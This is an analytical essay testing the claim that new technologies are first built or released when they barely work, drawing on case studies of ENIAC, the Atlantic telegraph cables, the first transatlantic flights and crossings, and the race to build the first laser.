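# Why new technologies are first released when they barely work

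## The claim that first versions are barely good enough

New technologies often work when they first appear but are of little use until they have been improved for years. Rick Korzekwa makes the broadest recent statement of this pattern in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies partly to forecast artificial intelligence. He writes that first versions are almost always "of very low practical value". His examples are the first ship to cross the Atlantic using steam, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first transatlantic flight, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin and the first laser. The clearest exception he knows of is the atomic bomb.

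A closely related idea is that inventors and firms release a capability as soon as they can make it work at all, without waiting until it works well. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

Korzekwa hedged his claim heavily. He based it on his overall impression after several years of research on technological progress. He looked for counterexamples but attempted no serious statistical test, and his stated aim was to present the pattern, with little attempt to prove it. The essay also describes three other patterns: progress speeds up after a major advance, lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one, and experts disagree about what will work until something does. He put the chance that at least one of the four is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. The chance that the claim about first versions is mostly wrong is lower. If the four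 patterns were equally doubtful and independent, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong, and Korzekwa rates two of the other three as less robust.

The sample is a bigger worry. Most of his technologies came from an earlier AI Impacts project on discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps ahead of a previous trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting around ninety suggestions, some from questions on Facebook and Quora, some through a bounty, and some by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It says the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It is not obvious whether this skew helps or hurts the claim about first versions. A technology that arrives with a jump has an identifiable first version, whereas one that grew by small changes out of something older may have none, so the sample probably leaves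 out many technologies to which the claim barely applies. It probably also leaves out inventions that began so badly that everyone gave up on them, which would have supported the claim.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg made much the same observation a quarter of a century earlier, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). He wrote that new technologies typically come into the world in "a very primitive condition" and owe their eventual uses to a long process of improvement. His main example is ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. It was more than 100 feet long and was unreliable because its 18,000 vacuum tubes all had to work at the same time. Rosenberg uses ENIAC to partly defend Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, who saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s. Watson may well have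 been right about computers like ENIAC, but he did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

Rosenberg calls his own evidence "anecdotal", and he chose his cases from among the most important innovations of the twentieth century, all of which eventually succeeded. His one statistic, from annual surveys, is that about 80% of research and development spending went to improving existing products. We would expect this if products reach the market unfinished, but also in any economy with many products to improve.

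He also points out that a new device may have low value even if it performs well, because people may not yet know what it is for. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the *New York Times* reported this in a small item on an inside page and suggested that the device might help make better hearing aids.

### Timing and quality

Testing any of this requires deciding when a technology begins, and there are at least three possible dates. *Feasibility* is the point at which existing knowledge, materials and money are enough to make the technology work at all. *Demonstration* is the first time someone shows it working, whether or not anyone else can buy or use it. *Release* is the first time people outside the maker's organisation can buy or use it.

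The distinction between the last two is old. *The structure of invention* (2007) recounts that the economist Joseph Schumpeter separated the invention of a technology from its commercial introduction, and both from its later spread. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, cites a count of 27 major electrical and mechanical innovations of the twentieth century, more than half of which took over ten years to get from invention to introduction. A maker can use those years to fix problems, so the first version that colleagues see in a laboratory may have little in common with the first version that customers see.

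Feasibility is much harder to date, because nobody observes it. A demonstration proves that a technology was feasible by that day, but not how much earlier it might have been. An electronic computer, for example, may or may not have been feasible in 1935. Vacuum tubes were on sale. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), a history from the Army laboratory that used the machine, puts the final amount of the Army's ENIAC contract at $486,804. Several governments and firms could have afforded that in 1935. It is harder to say whether anyone then knew enough to keep thousands of tubes running together. "Money" here means money that someone had, whether or not they chose to spend it on the project. Otherwise every neglected invention would count as infeasible until somebody took an interest, so no invention could be late.

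With those dates, we can separate two claims. The timing claim is that makers introduce a technology as soon as it is feasible. The quality claim is that the first version performs poorly.

The claim that first versions are barely good enough is independent of the claim that technologies arrive as soon as they can. Suppose chemists learn how to synthesise a class of compounds, and the first one they make, within the year, cures the disease they had in mind. That technology arrived as soon as it could and worked well from the start. Now suppose a workshop builds a machine that works terribly, though any competent blacksmith had the skills and materials to build it a century earlier. The machine was bad despite arriving very late, so a terrible first version does not show that anyone hurried.

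### Why a first success is usually a narrow one

Part of the claim that first versions are barely good enough follows from arithmetic. Suppose that performance on some measure rises in steps, that the technology counts as working once it passes a bar, and that somebody tries at every step. The last failure fell below the bar and the first success came one step later, so the first success clears the bar by less than one step. If each step multiplies performance by 1 + *s*, and the last failure scored *x*, below a bar *B*, then the first success scores *x*(1 + *s*), which is less than *B*(1 + *s*).

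If each version scores 20% higher than the one before and a technology needs 100 to work, the last failure might score 95 and the first success 114. But the technology may not become useful until it reaches 300, perhaps because the older method that already does the job scores about that. The next five versions, at 137, 164, 197, 236 and 284, would then work but not be worth having, and only the sixth, at 340, would pass 300. The exact score of the last failure hardly matters. With 20% steps, the first success always scores between 100 and 120, and passing 300 takes six more steps, or seven if the first success scored below about 100.5.

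Real progress is less regular, and the argument can fail when a single step is large. A fourfold improvement would take the same project from 95 to 380, past both the bar and the useful level. Such steps may not be rare. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) reported that the AI Impacts project searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that each abruptly added more than a century of progress on the earlier trend. But a century of progress can be small. By Korzekwa's figures, the energy per unit weight of conventional explosives rose only 20% in the hundred years before 1945, so a century's jump on that trend would equal one ordinary step in the example above.

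The argument also requires that people keep trying. If makers attempt nothing at the levels between 100 and 250, the first success will score more than 250 and look respectable. The timing claim therefore lends some support to the quality claim, because first versions will be barely good enough if makers pursue each capability as soon as it is feasible and the steps are small. By the same reasoning, late inventions should start out better than prompt ones, provided that parts and materials improved during the delay.

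If the bar is set at the level where the technology becomes useful, a version that barely clears it is already useful, and there is no poor period to explain. The arithmetic also applies most directly to demonstrations. A maker who keeps the 114 version in the laboratory and takes six more steps can release a good product, and outsiders may never hear of the bad one.

A first version can be worse than the arithmetic suggests on measures other than the one with the bar. Korzekwa argues that designers reach a milestone by pushing hard on the few things it requires and giving up others. ENIAC's designers wanted speed above all. Their machine could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, and its operators had to set up each new problem by hand, with switches and cables.

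### Whether the claim is true by definition

An obvious objection to this claim is that the "first" version of a technology is the earliest one people agree to count, which will tend to be the weakest. For example, the stricter the definition of a computer, the better the first computer will be.

Whether a first version barely worked can depend on which version is counted as the first, as ENIAC shows. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, note that lawyers and historians have long focused on when the machine first worked, whether it was really a computer, and whether it was general-purpose. In April 1948 its users finished converting it to read coded instructions from banks of switches, so operators no longer had to rewire it for each problem. Haigh and colleagues credit it as the first computer to run a program written in that modern form. The 1945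 machine took days or weeks to prepare for a new problem, whereas by the end of 1948 the converted machine was, in their judgment, the fastest and easiest-to-program computer in the world.

The complaint defeats the claim if the judge chooses the standard after seeing the case, but not if the standard is set beforehand, because then a first version can pass or fail. The first version can be compared with the technology already in use, with later versions, or with what its users needed, and ENIAC gets a different result on each comparison.

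ENIAC was much faster than existing methods. Weik records that a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a shell's 60-second trajectory. The differential analyser, the Army's best mechanical calculator, took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. But ENIAC was often out of action. According to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC*, a tube failed every day or two, and finding it among almost 18,000 was hard until the maintenance team cut the search to 15 minutes. A mailing-list post titled *core*, which summarises a later book by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, reports that ENIAC spent about one hour in 24 on useful runs in its early years.

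On a day with only one useful hour, ENIAC could compute 120 trajectories, while a differential analyser that ran all day and night without a fault could compute 96. So although ENIAC was thirty times faster, it may have produced only a quarter more in a day. The true margin was surely wider, since the analysers broke down too and ENIAC became more reliable. Weik writes that by February 1949 its operating difficulties were down to a minimum.

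ENIAC was hopeless compared with later computers. In 1961 Weik called it "a grotesque monster" that weighed over thirty tons and drew almost 200 kilowatts. Comparison with later versions is the weakest of the yardsticks, because the first version of any technology that improves a great deal will look bad in retrospect. The comparison is informative only when it includes a number, such as how many years the improvement took.

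ENIAC met some users' needs better than others'. The Army had ordered it to compute firing tables for the Second World War, but final assembly took place in the autumn of 1945, after the war was over. After the machine moved to the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, it did little useful work for the rest of 1947. However, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had a backlog of enormous calculations and nothing faster to run them on, so even an unreliable ENIAC was valuable to them.

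The best quantitative test of this claim that fixed its measure of performance in advance is *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010). It covers all 36 technologies that firms had ever commercialised in seven markets, including lighting, computer printers and painkillers. Each technology had to rest on a distinct scientific principle, so the fluorescent lamp and the LED are separate technologies, but a better filament is not a new one. The paper uses one main measure of performance for each market, such as lumens per watt for lighting, and compares each technology at market entry with the best one already there.

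Seventeen of the 36 technologies (47%) performed worse than the incumbent when they entered the market. In lighting, the LED performed worse when it entered in 1971, while arc-discharge and gas-discharge lamps performed better. Most of the new technologies also cost more than the incumbent, including 88% of those that performed worse and 89% of those that performed better. These percentages imply that only two of the 36 were both better and cheaper than the incumbent at entry.

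Forty-seven per cent is far below "almost always", but it does not refute Korzekwa, because Sood and Tellis date entry from the first commercial product, while his examples are mostly demonstrations. They found that the underlying principle often came out of a laboratory years or decades before the product. Perhaps about half of new technologies have outgrown their worst stage by the time anyone sells them. A technology that enters below the incumbent can still be useful. Sood and Tellis found that a new technology almost always brought some other advantage, such as the compactness of liquid-crystal displays, and a minority of buyers may care more about that than about the main measure. The threshold argument assumes even steps of 20% for convenience, but in their data performance mostly rose in irregular spurts with long flat stretches between them.

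Rosenberg describes a very early gas turbine that outperformed existing aircraft engines on the measure sceptics had used to dismiss the technology. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines for aircraft quite impractical because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, less than half the figure for existing engines. This comparison doesn't account for fuel use or wear.

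Korzekwa gives three explanations, which he calls largely speculative, for why makers would so often begin with something poor. First, the minimal version is the easiest to build, because each practical requirement that a designer drops makes the rest of the problem simpler. Second, competition forces early release, because if a maker holds back to improve a design, someone else may finish first. Third, makers learn from use, as the Army's staff did when their records of ENIAC's failed tubes led to better tubes.

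## First Atlantic crossings by steamship, telegraph cable and aeroplane

Three of Korzekwa's examples are first crossings of the Atlantic. They are useful to compare because ships already carried people and messages across it, so each new method had an obvious competitor.

The record is patchiest for steam. The usual candidate for the first crossing is the *Savannah*, an American sailing ship with an auxiliary steam engine, which reached Liverpool in 1819 after travelling mostly under sail. Korzekwa writes that the first steam crossing was slower than a fast sailing ship, although it is debatable whether the *Savannah* was a bad steamship or a sailing ship with an engine. Regular steam passenger services began about twenty years later. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, crossings took more than ten days at first and about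 six by the 1870s. Steamers took over passengers before freight, partly because they had to fill much of their holds with coal. Historian Bruce Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2020) recounts that in 1855 the American businessman Cyrus Field still used a sailing ship to send 75 miles of telegraph cable from Britain to Newfoundland.

### What engineers knew about long cables

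Field next planned a cable across the whole ocean. Engineers had linked Dover and Calais in 1851, but an Atlantic cable would be more than six times longer than any laid before.

The builders of the first Atlantic cable already knew that long undersea cables blur signals. An insulated copper wire surrounded by seawater stores electric charge, so it has to charge before a pulse registers at the far end, and discharge before a clerk can make out the next one. In 1855 William Thomson, a Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out how this delay should grow with distance. It depends on the wire's resistance multiplied by the charge the wire stores at a given voltage, and both increase in proportion to length. For a cable *L* miles long, with resistance *r* per mile and stored charge *c* per mile at that voltage, the delay is therefore proportional to *rcL*².

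Thomson applied this rule to a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, which carried at most five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and therefore 36 times slower. Making the copper and insulation six times as thick would only match the Black Sea line's speed, since resistance falls with the square of a wire's diameter, and would take 36 times as much material per mile, which would be far too expensive.

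Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, dismissed as "a fiction of the schools" the rule that signal delay grows with the square of a wire's length. He had measured a delay of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire and 0.79 seconds through 498 miles. The delay was about ten times as long for six times the length, when under the rule it should have been 36 times as long. He had also sent signals down three separately insulated wires at once, found that the delay got longer, and concluded that a thicker conductor would not help.

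Thomson answered that the result of such a test depends on how the operator sends the pulses and how sensitive the receiver is. He also pointed out that three separate wires are not equivalent to one thick one, because together they have a third of the resistance of a single wire but store about three times the charge, so *rc* hardly changes. But he conceded that he had been too quick to blame the Black Sea line's slowness on its length, since its instruments were badly chosen and adjusted. He now calculated that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry 17 letters a minute, enough to make money. Whitehouse was therefore right that Thomson's first forecast was too pessimistic, although he was wrong about thick wires.

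### Why the company hurried

Field and his partners registered the Atlantic Telegraph Company in October 1856 and promised investors a working telegraph by the following summer. A committee of three directors, none of them a cable engineer, took ten days to recommend a design. Its core had 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. Charles Bright, the company's chief engineer, later said he had wanted nearly four times as much. Whitehouse, by then the company's electrician, asked for three more months to test samples, and by his account Field replied "Pooh, nonsense". Missing the summer would have delayed the project by a year.

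Hunt reports that John Watkins Brett, one of Field's partners, later admitted that haste had caused many of the cable project's problems, and said that the company had needed to promise quick completion to attract investors. The investors put up £350,000, but the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million. Fear of a rival does not seem to explain the rush. Field's American company held a fifty-year monopoly on landing telegraph cables in Newfoundland. Other routes were possible, and an American promoter, Tal Shaffner, wanted to build a northern one, but the powerful British telegraph interests did not support him.

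Some improvements would have cost very little. Early in 1857 Thomson found that copper wire from one supplier conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, though almost everyone had assumed that all reasonably pure copper was alike. By the time the company acted, its manufacturers had finished 2,500 miles of cable. When the company ordered more to replace a length lost at sea, it insisted on tested copper. This raised the price of the core from £40 to £42 a mile and, by Whitehouse's figures, improved conductivity by 28 to 30% over average wire.

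The table below converts the main forecasts and results into words per hour. The figures before August 1858 come from Hunt. The rate for the Queen's message is derived from the operators' log in *Messages Carried by the 1858 Atlantic Telegraph Cable* (Burns, 2024), and the 1866 rate comes from *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* (Burns, 2020).

| Date | Forecast or result | Words per hour |
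|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Rate implied by Thomson's first estimate | about 8 |
| October 1856 | Forecast by Samuel Morse, the American telegraph inventor | at least 600 |
| November 1856 | Thomson's revised estimate | about 170 |
| November 1856 | Whitehouse's forecast to Glasgow investors | about 420 |
| August 1857 | Test through the whole cable, on board ship | 75 |
| January 1858 | Whitehouse's trials on land | 240 by his account, about 60 by a witness's |
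| August 1858 | The Queen's message, before an interruption | about 11 |
| 1866 | The second working cable | 360–480 |

### Three weeks of service

Five attempts to lay the cable failed. The sixth succeeded on 5 August 1858, to general surprise. Whitehouse's receiving instruments were nearly useless. The longest word that anyone in Ireland received entirely on one of them was "be". The Irish operators switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, in which a faint current turns a tiny mirror and moves a spot of light, and on 10 August they read their first words from Newfoundland.

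Six days later they began to send Queen Victoria's greeting to President James Buchanan. Cookson, in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, says that its 98 words took sixteen and a half hours. According to the log in Burns, it took about two hours less, from 4.15 p.m. to 6.48 the next morning. Both figures make the cable seem slower than it was, because they include a break that began at 6.29 p.m., when the operators stopped for repairs that Whitehouse had ordered against the directors' instructions. By then they had sent 25 words in 134 minutes, and at that rate the whole message would have taken about nine hours. On 27 August they also needed nine hours to send a news bulletin of roughly 90 words.

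The cable's service was erratic. On 18 August, when engineers spent much of the day working on the cable in the harbour at the Irish end, neither station read a word from the other. On 20 August both stations cleared all their messages, and the clerks had time to chat about the mosquitoes in Newfoundland. On the night of 23 August the Irish station sent one message eight times without getting a reply.

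The cable carried its last readable words on 1 September, 22 days after the first ones. Some accounts say it lasted six weeks or more, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology dates its end to 20 October. Stray signals after 1 September may explain the difference. Thomson's tests placed the main fault 200 to 400 miles from Ireland, probably in water too deep for repairs.

Korzekwa says that the engineers' disagreement about how signals travel led to the cable's failure. This seems too simple, because the cable was damaged in other ways. Part of it had sat in hot sun before loading, which softened its insulation and let the copper drift off centre. The cable then spent a winter in open sheds, and a severe Atlantic storm kinked it. Whitehouse sent pulses of thousands of volts into it from induction coils five feet long, and Hunt thinks the pulses most likely worsened existing damage.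 Even Thomson, who knew that a thicker core would have carried signals faster, later called the thin one a good choice for a first attempt given the money available.

### The 1866 cable

An official committee reported in 1861 that early submarine cables had failed from causes that "might have been guarded against" with enough preliminary investigation (quoted by the American broadcaster PBS). This conclusion suited the promoters. *Redeeming Failure* (Hunt, 2020) describes how they wanted to show that the first cable had failed through a series of correctable errors, and not because the task was impossible. The next cable largely proved them right.

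The new cable had a core of pure copper under four layers of insulation and weighed nearly twice as much as the old one, according to Amusing Planet's *The 1866 Transatlantic Communications Cable* (2022). IET's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cables 1865-1866* adds that engineers tested it carefully during manufacture and again on board. They laid it from Brunel's *Great Eastern*, the only ship large enough to carry all of it. The first attempt, in 1865, failed when the cable snapped shortly before reaching Newfoundland. *The Man History Forgot (Part 5)* (Ash and Burns, 2021) reports that the backers then raised another £600,000. In July 1866 the ship finished laying a second cable, and the crew also recovered and completed the 1865 one.

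Learning from use explains only part of this improvement. The 1858 failure led to better electrical standards and measurements, which engineers needed to check cables and find faults. However, Thomson had discovered the copper problem before the first cable was in service, and engineers did not need a failure to know that they should test cables. More time and money would have produced a better first version.

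### How poor the 1858 cable was

The 1858 cable was much faster than a ship for short messages. Cookson estimates that a dispatch would otherwise have taken perhaps twelve days, by steamer and inland telegraph. Even at sixteen and a half hours, the cable was about seventeen times faster. But at 11 words an hour, it could send only about 3,200 words in twelve days of continuous running, so anything longer would have arrived sooner by post. At the 1866 rate, the limit was around 120,000 words, the length of a long novel.

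The size of the jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a message of 140 characters, a length it calls somewhat arbitrary. On that measure, the 1858 cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the 1866 cable added another 1,335. But the group's *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which multiplied the amount of information a line can carry per second by the distance covered, found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. That paper carries a warning about uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

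The British government benefited from the cable, but it never opened to the public, so merchants who wanted cotton prices couldn't use it. On 31 August the government sent orders cancelling the return of two regiments from Canada, whose help it no longer needed against the rebellion in India. The two orders took about eleven hours to get through and saved roughly £50,000, a seventh of the company's original capital. On 30 August Field was still asking when the cable would open to the public, and one of the last messages told him that the directors were on their way to arrange it.

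The 1858 cable was a demonstration that a few privileged outsiders managed to use. The 1866 cable was the first on which any merchant could buy a message, and it worked well. Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*, reports the economist Claudia Steinwender's finding that the average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound after the cable opened. She calculated that average daily cotton exports rose by 37%. But the service was expensive. PBS puts early traffic at only about 50 messages a day, and The Digital Antiquarian (2022), a history blog, says that even in 1875 a transatlantic telegram cost a dollar a word.

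This supports the quality claim for demonstrations but counts against it for releases. The company did intend to sell the bad version, though, and would have if the cable had lasted a little longer.

### What the converted bomber gave up

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy, a First World War bomber, non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland. The seaplane NC-4 had crossed the Atlantic the month before, but it made six stops and took 23 days, far longer than a liner. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots, according to AI Impacts. The steamship *Oregon* had set a record of 18.6 knots in 1884, and no liner since had come close to 106. But the Vimy carried only two men, and it crash-landed in Ireland.

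In 1913 the London *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 for the first flight between North America and Britain or Ireland within 72 hours. The rules rewarded only the crossing itself. The First World War interrupted the competition but greatly improved aircraft, and Alcock and Brown made the crossing seven months after the Armistice, about as promptly as the timing claim would predict.

Korzekwa uses this flight to explain why first versions are poor. An aeroplane can lift only so much, so every kilogram of bombs or passengers means a kilogram less fuel. Suppose a bomber can lift four tonnes besides its crew, and crossing the ocean burns four tonnes of fuel. If its owners replace the bombs with fuel, it can just get across. To carry a tonne of cargo as well, it must lift five tonnes, which takes larger wings and engines. These weigh more and burn more fuel, so five tonnes is no longer enough. The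 owners now need a new aeroplane instead of a converted bomber.

Keeping everything else as good as before also slows designers down, because they must work out more on paper before they can try anything. Designers who are free to sacrifice other properties can alter an existing machine a little at a time and see what happens.

If this is right, a first version should be poor mainly in the properties its makers gave up. The Vimy fits well, since it was fast and had a long range but could carry almost nothing. The 1858 cable fits less well. Its designers paid more attention to whether it would survive being laid than to how well it would carry signals, and a thicker core would have been heavier and more expensive. But the company went without tested copper through ignorance and haste rather than as a trade-off, since tested copper would have made the signals faster for a few per cent more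 money without weakening the cable.

Aeroplanes took twenty years to offer scheduled passenger service across the Atlantic, as liners did. The first passengers on such a service flew in June 1939, according to the company MiGFlug's aviation blog. They travelled by flying boat, because in the 1930s there were almost no runways long enough for heavy long-range aircraft. Part of the delay therefore had little to do with the first aeroplane's shortcomings. Shipping companies did not start to abandon their Atlantic liner services until the 1950s.

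### How fast crossings improved

Korzekwa argues that progress speeds up after a change of method. By his figures, the average speed of sailing ships crossing the Atlantic doubled in roughly 300 years, steamships then doubled their speed in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40.

The figure for sailing ships is the least reliable. For the years between 1493 and 1841, AI Impacts relied on a database of slave voyages, which yielded only three record crossings, all so fast that the group suspected errors or unusual circumstances. It did not look for jumps in this period, when steam arrived, so its data cannot be used to tell whether steam made progress faster or progress was already speeding up. The records from 1841 to 1909 are better, because shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. But the competition may also have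 made ships improve faster.

AI Impacts counts the 1919 flight as a jump of 351 years of progress. The same method finds a larger jump, of 1,465 years, in 1493, because Columbus crossed faster on his second voyage than on his first. The group attributes that jump to non-technological causes such as luck and experience.

Aircraft speeds did not surge after 1919 either. The record rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 174 in 1938 and 288 in 1945, gains of 64% in nineteen years and 66% in seven. But speed was never the Vimy's weakness, and AI Impacts did not measure how many people an aeroplane could carry across or how often it arrived safely. A separate AI Impacts study of how fast a military payload could cross the ocean included any craft that could have carried one. It also lists the 1919 bomber at 106 knots, although Korzekwa says a bomber converted for range may have to give up its bombs.

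At first, the cable improved faster than the steamship or the aeroplane. Between 1858 and 1866 its transmission rate rose more than thirtyfold, from about 11 words an hour to between 360 and 480. The next sixfold gain took until 1898, when long cables with automatic equipment reached 2,400 words an hour. But much of the early gain was recovery from a botched start. The 1866 cable was only two to three times faster than the 170 words an hour that Thomson had calculated in 1856 for a cable of ordinary thickness.

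## The race to build the first laser

Rosenberg points out that the laser was not a substitute for anything that already existed. Unlike the first Atlantic cable and the first transatlantic aeroplane, it had no obvious competitor, so we have to judge the first laser against later lasers, or against what people wanted lasers for.

A laser emits light whose waves have almost the same wavelength, travel in almost the same direction and stay in step. Lamplight is less orderly because each atom in a lamp emits light at a random moment and in a random direction. In 1916 Albert Einstein proposed another way for atoms to emit light, now called stimulated emission. When light of the right wavelength passes an atom that holds extra energy, it can trigger the atom to add an identical wave. A laser repeats this process many times.

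### What a working laser required

Hecht explains in *The Discovery of the Laser* that builders needed a material with suitable atoms, a way to excite them, and a cavity, usually a pair of mirrors, to keep the light passing through the material. Exciting enough atoms was the hard part. Atoms in the lower energy state absorb the same light that excited atoms amplify, so the light grows only if excited atoms outnumber those in the lower state.

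Mirrors lose some light at every bounce. If one pass through the material multiplies the light by *G*, and each mirror returns a fraction *R* of it, the light builds up only when *GR* is greater than 1, and otherwise the material just glows. With mirrors that return 95% of the light, each pass has to add at least 5.3%.

Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had already used stimulated emission to amplify microwaves. In 1957 he realised that visible light would need no more excited atoms than microwaves did. In December 1958 he published design principles for a laser with his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow, who worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The principles were now public, but nobody knew which material would work.

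### The competing designs

Townes's students at Columbia tried to excite potassium vapour with a potassium lamp. The vapour darkened the glass tube, attacked its seals and often caused blowups during distillation (Bromberg, *The Birth of the Laser*, 1988).

Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had independently worked out a laser design that used mirrors and taken his notes to a notary in November 1957. He then joined TRG, a small military contractor, which asked the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency for $300,000 to build a laser. The agency gave it $999,000. But the project was secret, and Gould could not work on it because his past involvement with communists prevented him from getting a security clearance.

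| Team | Material and method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes Research Laboratories (Theodore Maiman) | Pink ruby and a flash lamp | Worked in May 1960 |
| Columbia (Townes) | Potassium vapour and a potassium lamp | Dropped after Maiman's success |
| TRG (Gould's project) | Several materials | Copied the ruby laser within three weeks of the news |
| IBM (Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson) | Calcium fluoride crystals containing uranium or samarium | Both worked by early December 1960 |
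| Bell Labs (Ali Javan) | Helium and neon gas with an electric discharge | Worked in December 1960 |
| Bell Labs (Schawlow) | Cooled dark ruby | Worked by the end of 1960 |

### Why Schawlow ruled out pink ruby

Ruby is aluminium oxide with a little chromium in it. The chromium atoms absorb green light, settle into a longer-lived excited state, and then glow red as they fall back to their lowest state. Most atoms are normally in that state, so a lamp must excite more than 500 of every 1,000 before the crystal can amplify red light. In some other materials, the light-emitting atoms fall to a nearly empty intermediate state. If only one atom in 1,000 is in that state, two excited atoms are enough to outnumber it.

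At a conference in September 1959, Schawlow dismissed pink ruby for this reason and because it seemed inefficient. Irwin Wieder, a physicist at Westinghouse, had estimated that only about 1% of the light the crystal absorbed reached the useful excited state. Schawlow preferred dark ruby, which has more chromium and, when cold, a nearly empty intermediate state.

Maiman, who had just built a compact ruby microwave amplifier, distrusted Wieder's figure and measured the efficiency himself. *And then there was light* (Rigby, 2010) puts his result at about 75%, although Hecht says it was nearly 100%. At 75%, a lamp needs to supply only one seventy-fifth as much light as at 1%. Three former Bell Labs physicists, Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010), recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that Schawlow's own group also found a high efficiency that December. Maiman still had to empty the lowest state.

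### How Maiman got ruby to work

Maiman calculated that even the brightest arc lamp available would barely keep a ruby laser going, so he gave up on a continuous beam, much as Alcock and Brown had given up cargo. A lamp that flashes for a few thousandths of a second can be far brighter than one that stays on, and a single flash would be enough to show that a laser could work. He had read that photographers' flash lamps could briefly be as bright as an object at 8,000 kelvin, compared with about 5,500 for the Sun.

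Theodore Maiman ordered coiled flash lamps in three sizes and used the smallest. He put a fingertip-sized ruby inside the coil, with silver on both ends and a small hole in the silver to let light out. A shiny metal cylinder around the lamp reflected light back onto the ruby. On 16 May 1960, he and his assistant, Irnee D'Haenens, raised the voltage step by step. Hecht writes that the red pulses became much brighter above 950 volts.

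Maiman's widow recalled that Hughes, an aircraft company with little obvious use for a laser, had given him nine months and $50,000. The money was about a twentieth of TRG's contract.

### What the first laser could and could not do

The first laser produced brief flashes of red light, and almost all the evidence that it was a laser came from measuring them. Ruby's red glow normally faded over 3.8 milliseconds, but after strong flashes from the lamp it faded in 0.6. One of ruby's two red wavelengths, normally twice as strong as the other, became fifty times as strong as the other. The evidence published in Maiman (1960), *Stimulated Optical Radiation in Ruby*, was this change in the spectrum.

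Nobody saw a narrow beam from the first laser. Korzekwa says its spot was too dim to photograph, but even this may overstate how well it worked. Townes reports in *The first laser* that he asked several of the Hughes researchers whether they had seen a bright beam, and they had not. The laser's ruby was left over from earlier experiments and had poor optical quality.

Nelson and colleagues go further, arguing that the device amplified light but never reached the threshold at which light builds up between the mirrors. They had a stake in the question because their own team at Bell Labs reported the threshold and the beam. But Maiman's group did write in 1961 that its first crystals had shown no clear evidence of a threshold. Townes, who also had ties to Bell Labs, still considers the change in the spectrum definite proof of laser action.

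The dispute affects how bad the first laser was. On 20 July Maiman received three rubies that a supplier had grown for him, and the same day he saw a sharp threshold and a bright spot on the wall. If a laser must have a beam, this was the first one, and it was quite good. Otherwise the first laser was his earlier version, which was poor, although its worst fault lasted only nine weeks.

Fear of a rival affected when Hughes announced the laser. A colleague phoned from a conference to warn, wrongly, that Columbia was close to success, so Hughes called a press conference for 7 July. The better crystals arrived thirteen days later. Many scientists were sceptical. A reporter from *Time* told Nelson that he had remained unconvinced until he saw the Bell Labs laser in October.

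### Whether the easiest design won

Korzekwa thinks Maiman won because his rivals pursued designs that were more clearly practical but much harder to build. Javan's laser fits this explanation well. It produced a continuous beam, which was better suited to communications, but it first worked on 12 December 1960, almost seven months after Maiman's. Javan had begun systematic work by October 1958, so his laser took about 26 months, compared with about eight for Maiman's. Javan took longer partly because he chose to study the physics of his gases in detail before trying to build anything.

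Schawlow fits less well, since he expected dark ruby to give only pulses too, and he rejected pink ruby because he thought it wouldn't work. John Sanders, who had less than a year as a visitor at Bell Labs, also took a quick trial-and-error approach, using pure helium, without success. Few people in 1959 thought ruby was the easy choice it now appears to be.

A weaker version of the explanation seems more plausible. When several teams try different designs, the easiest design will tend to work first, even if nobody knew beforehand which one it was. That design need not be the most useful, so the first version could be impractical even if every team was trying to build something practical.

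People had uses in mind for the laser before it was built. Gould's 1957 notes listed radar, communication and heating matter to the temperatures of nuclear fusion, and the Pentagon hoped for beam weapons. Maiman preferred solids to gases partly because he expected them to allow smaller, more rugged and more powerful devices. But he built his May 1960 device to test whether ruby could work, and it was not ready for any of these uses.

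### Whether the laser was late

Maiman built the first laser only seventeen months after Schawlow and Townes published their paper. But Townes asks why nobody had invented it by 1930, when at least some people understood all the necessary physics. The American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* also says that scientists in the 1930s already had the theory and the optical techniques.

This counts against the timing claim, although thirty years probably overstates the delay. Building a laser required materials as well as physics, and Maiman relied on a very bright flash lamp, synthetic ruby and years of other people's work on ruby microwave amplifiers. If the laser was late, that may help explain why it improved so quickly, since Maiman could order lamps and better crystals from suppliers.

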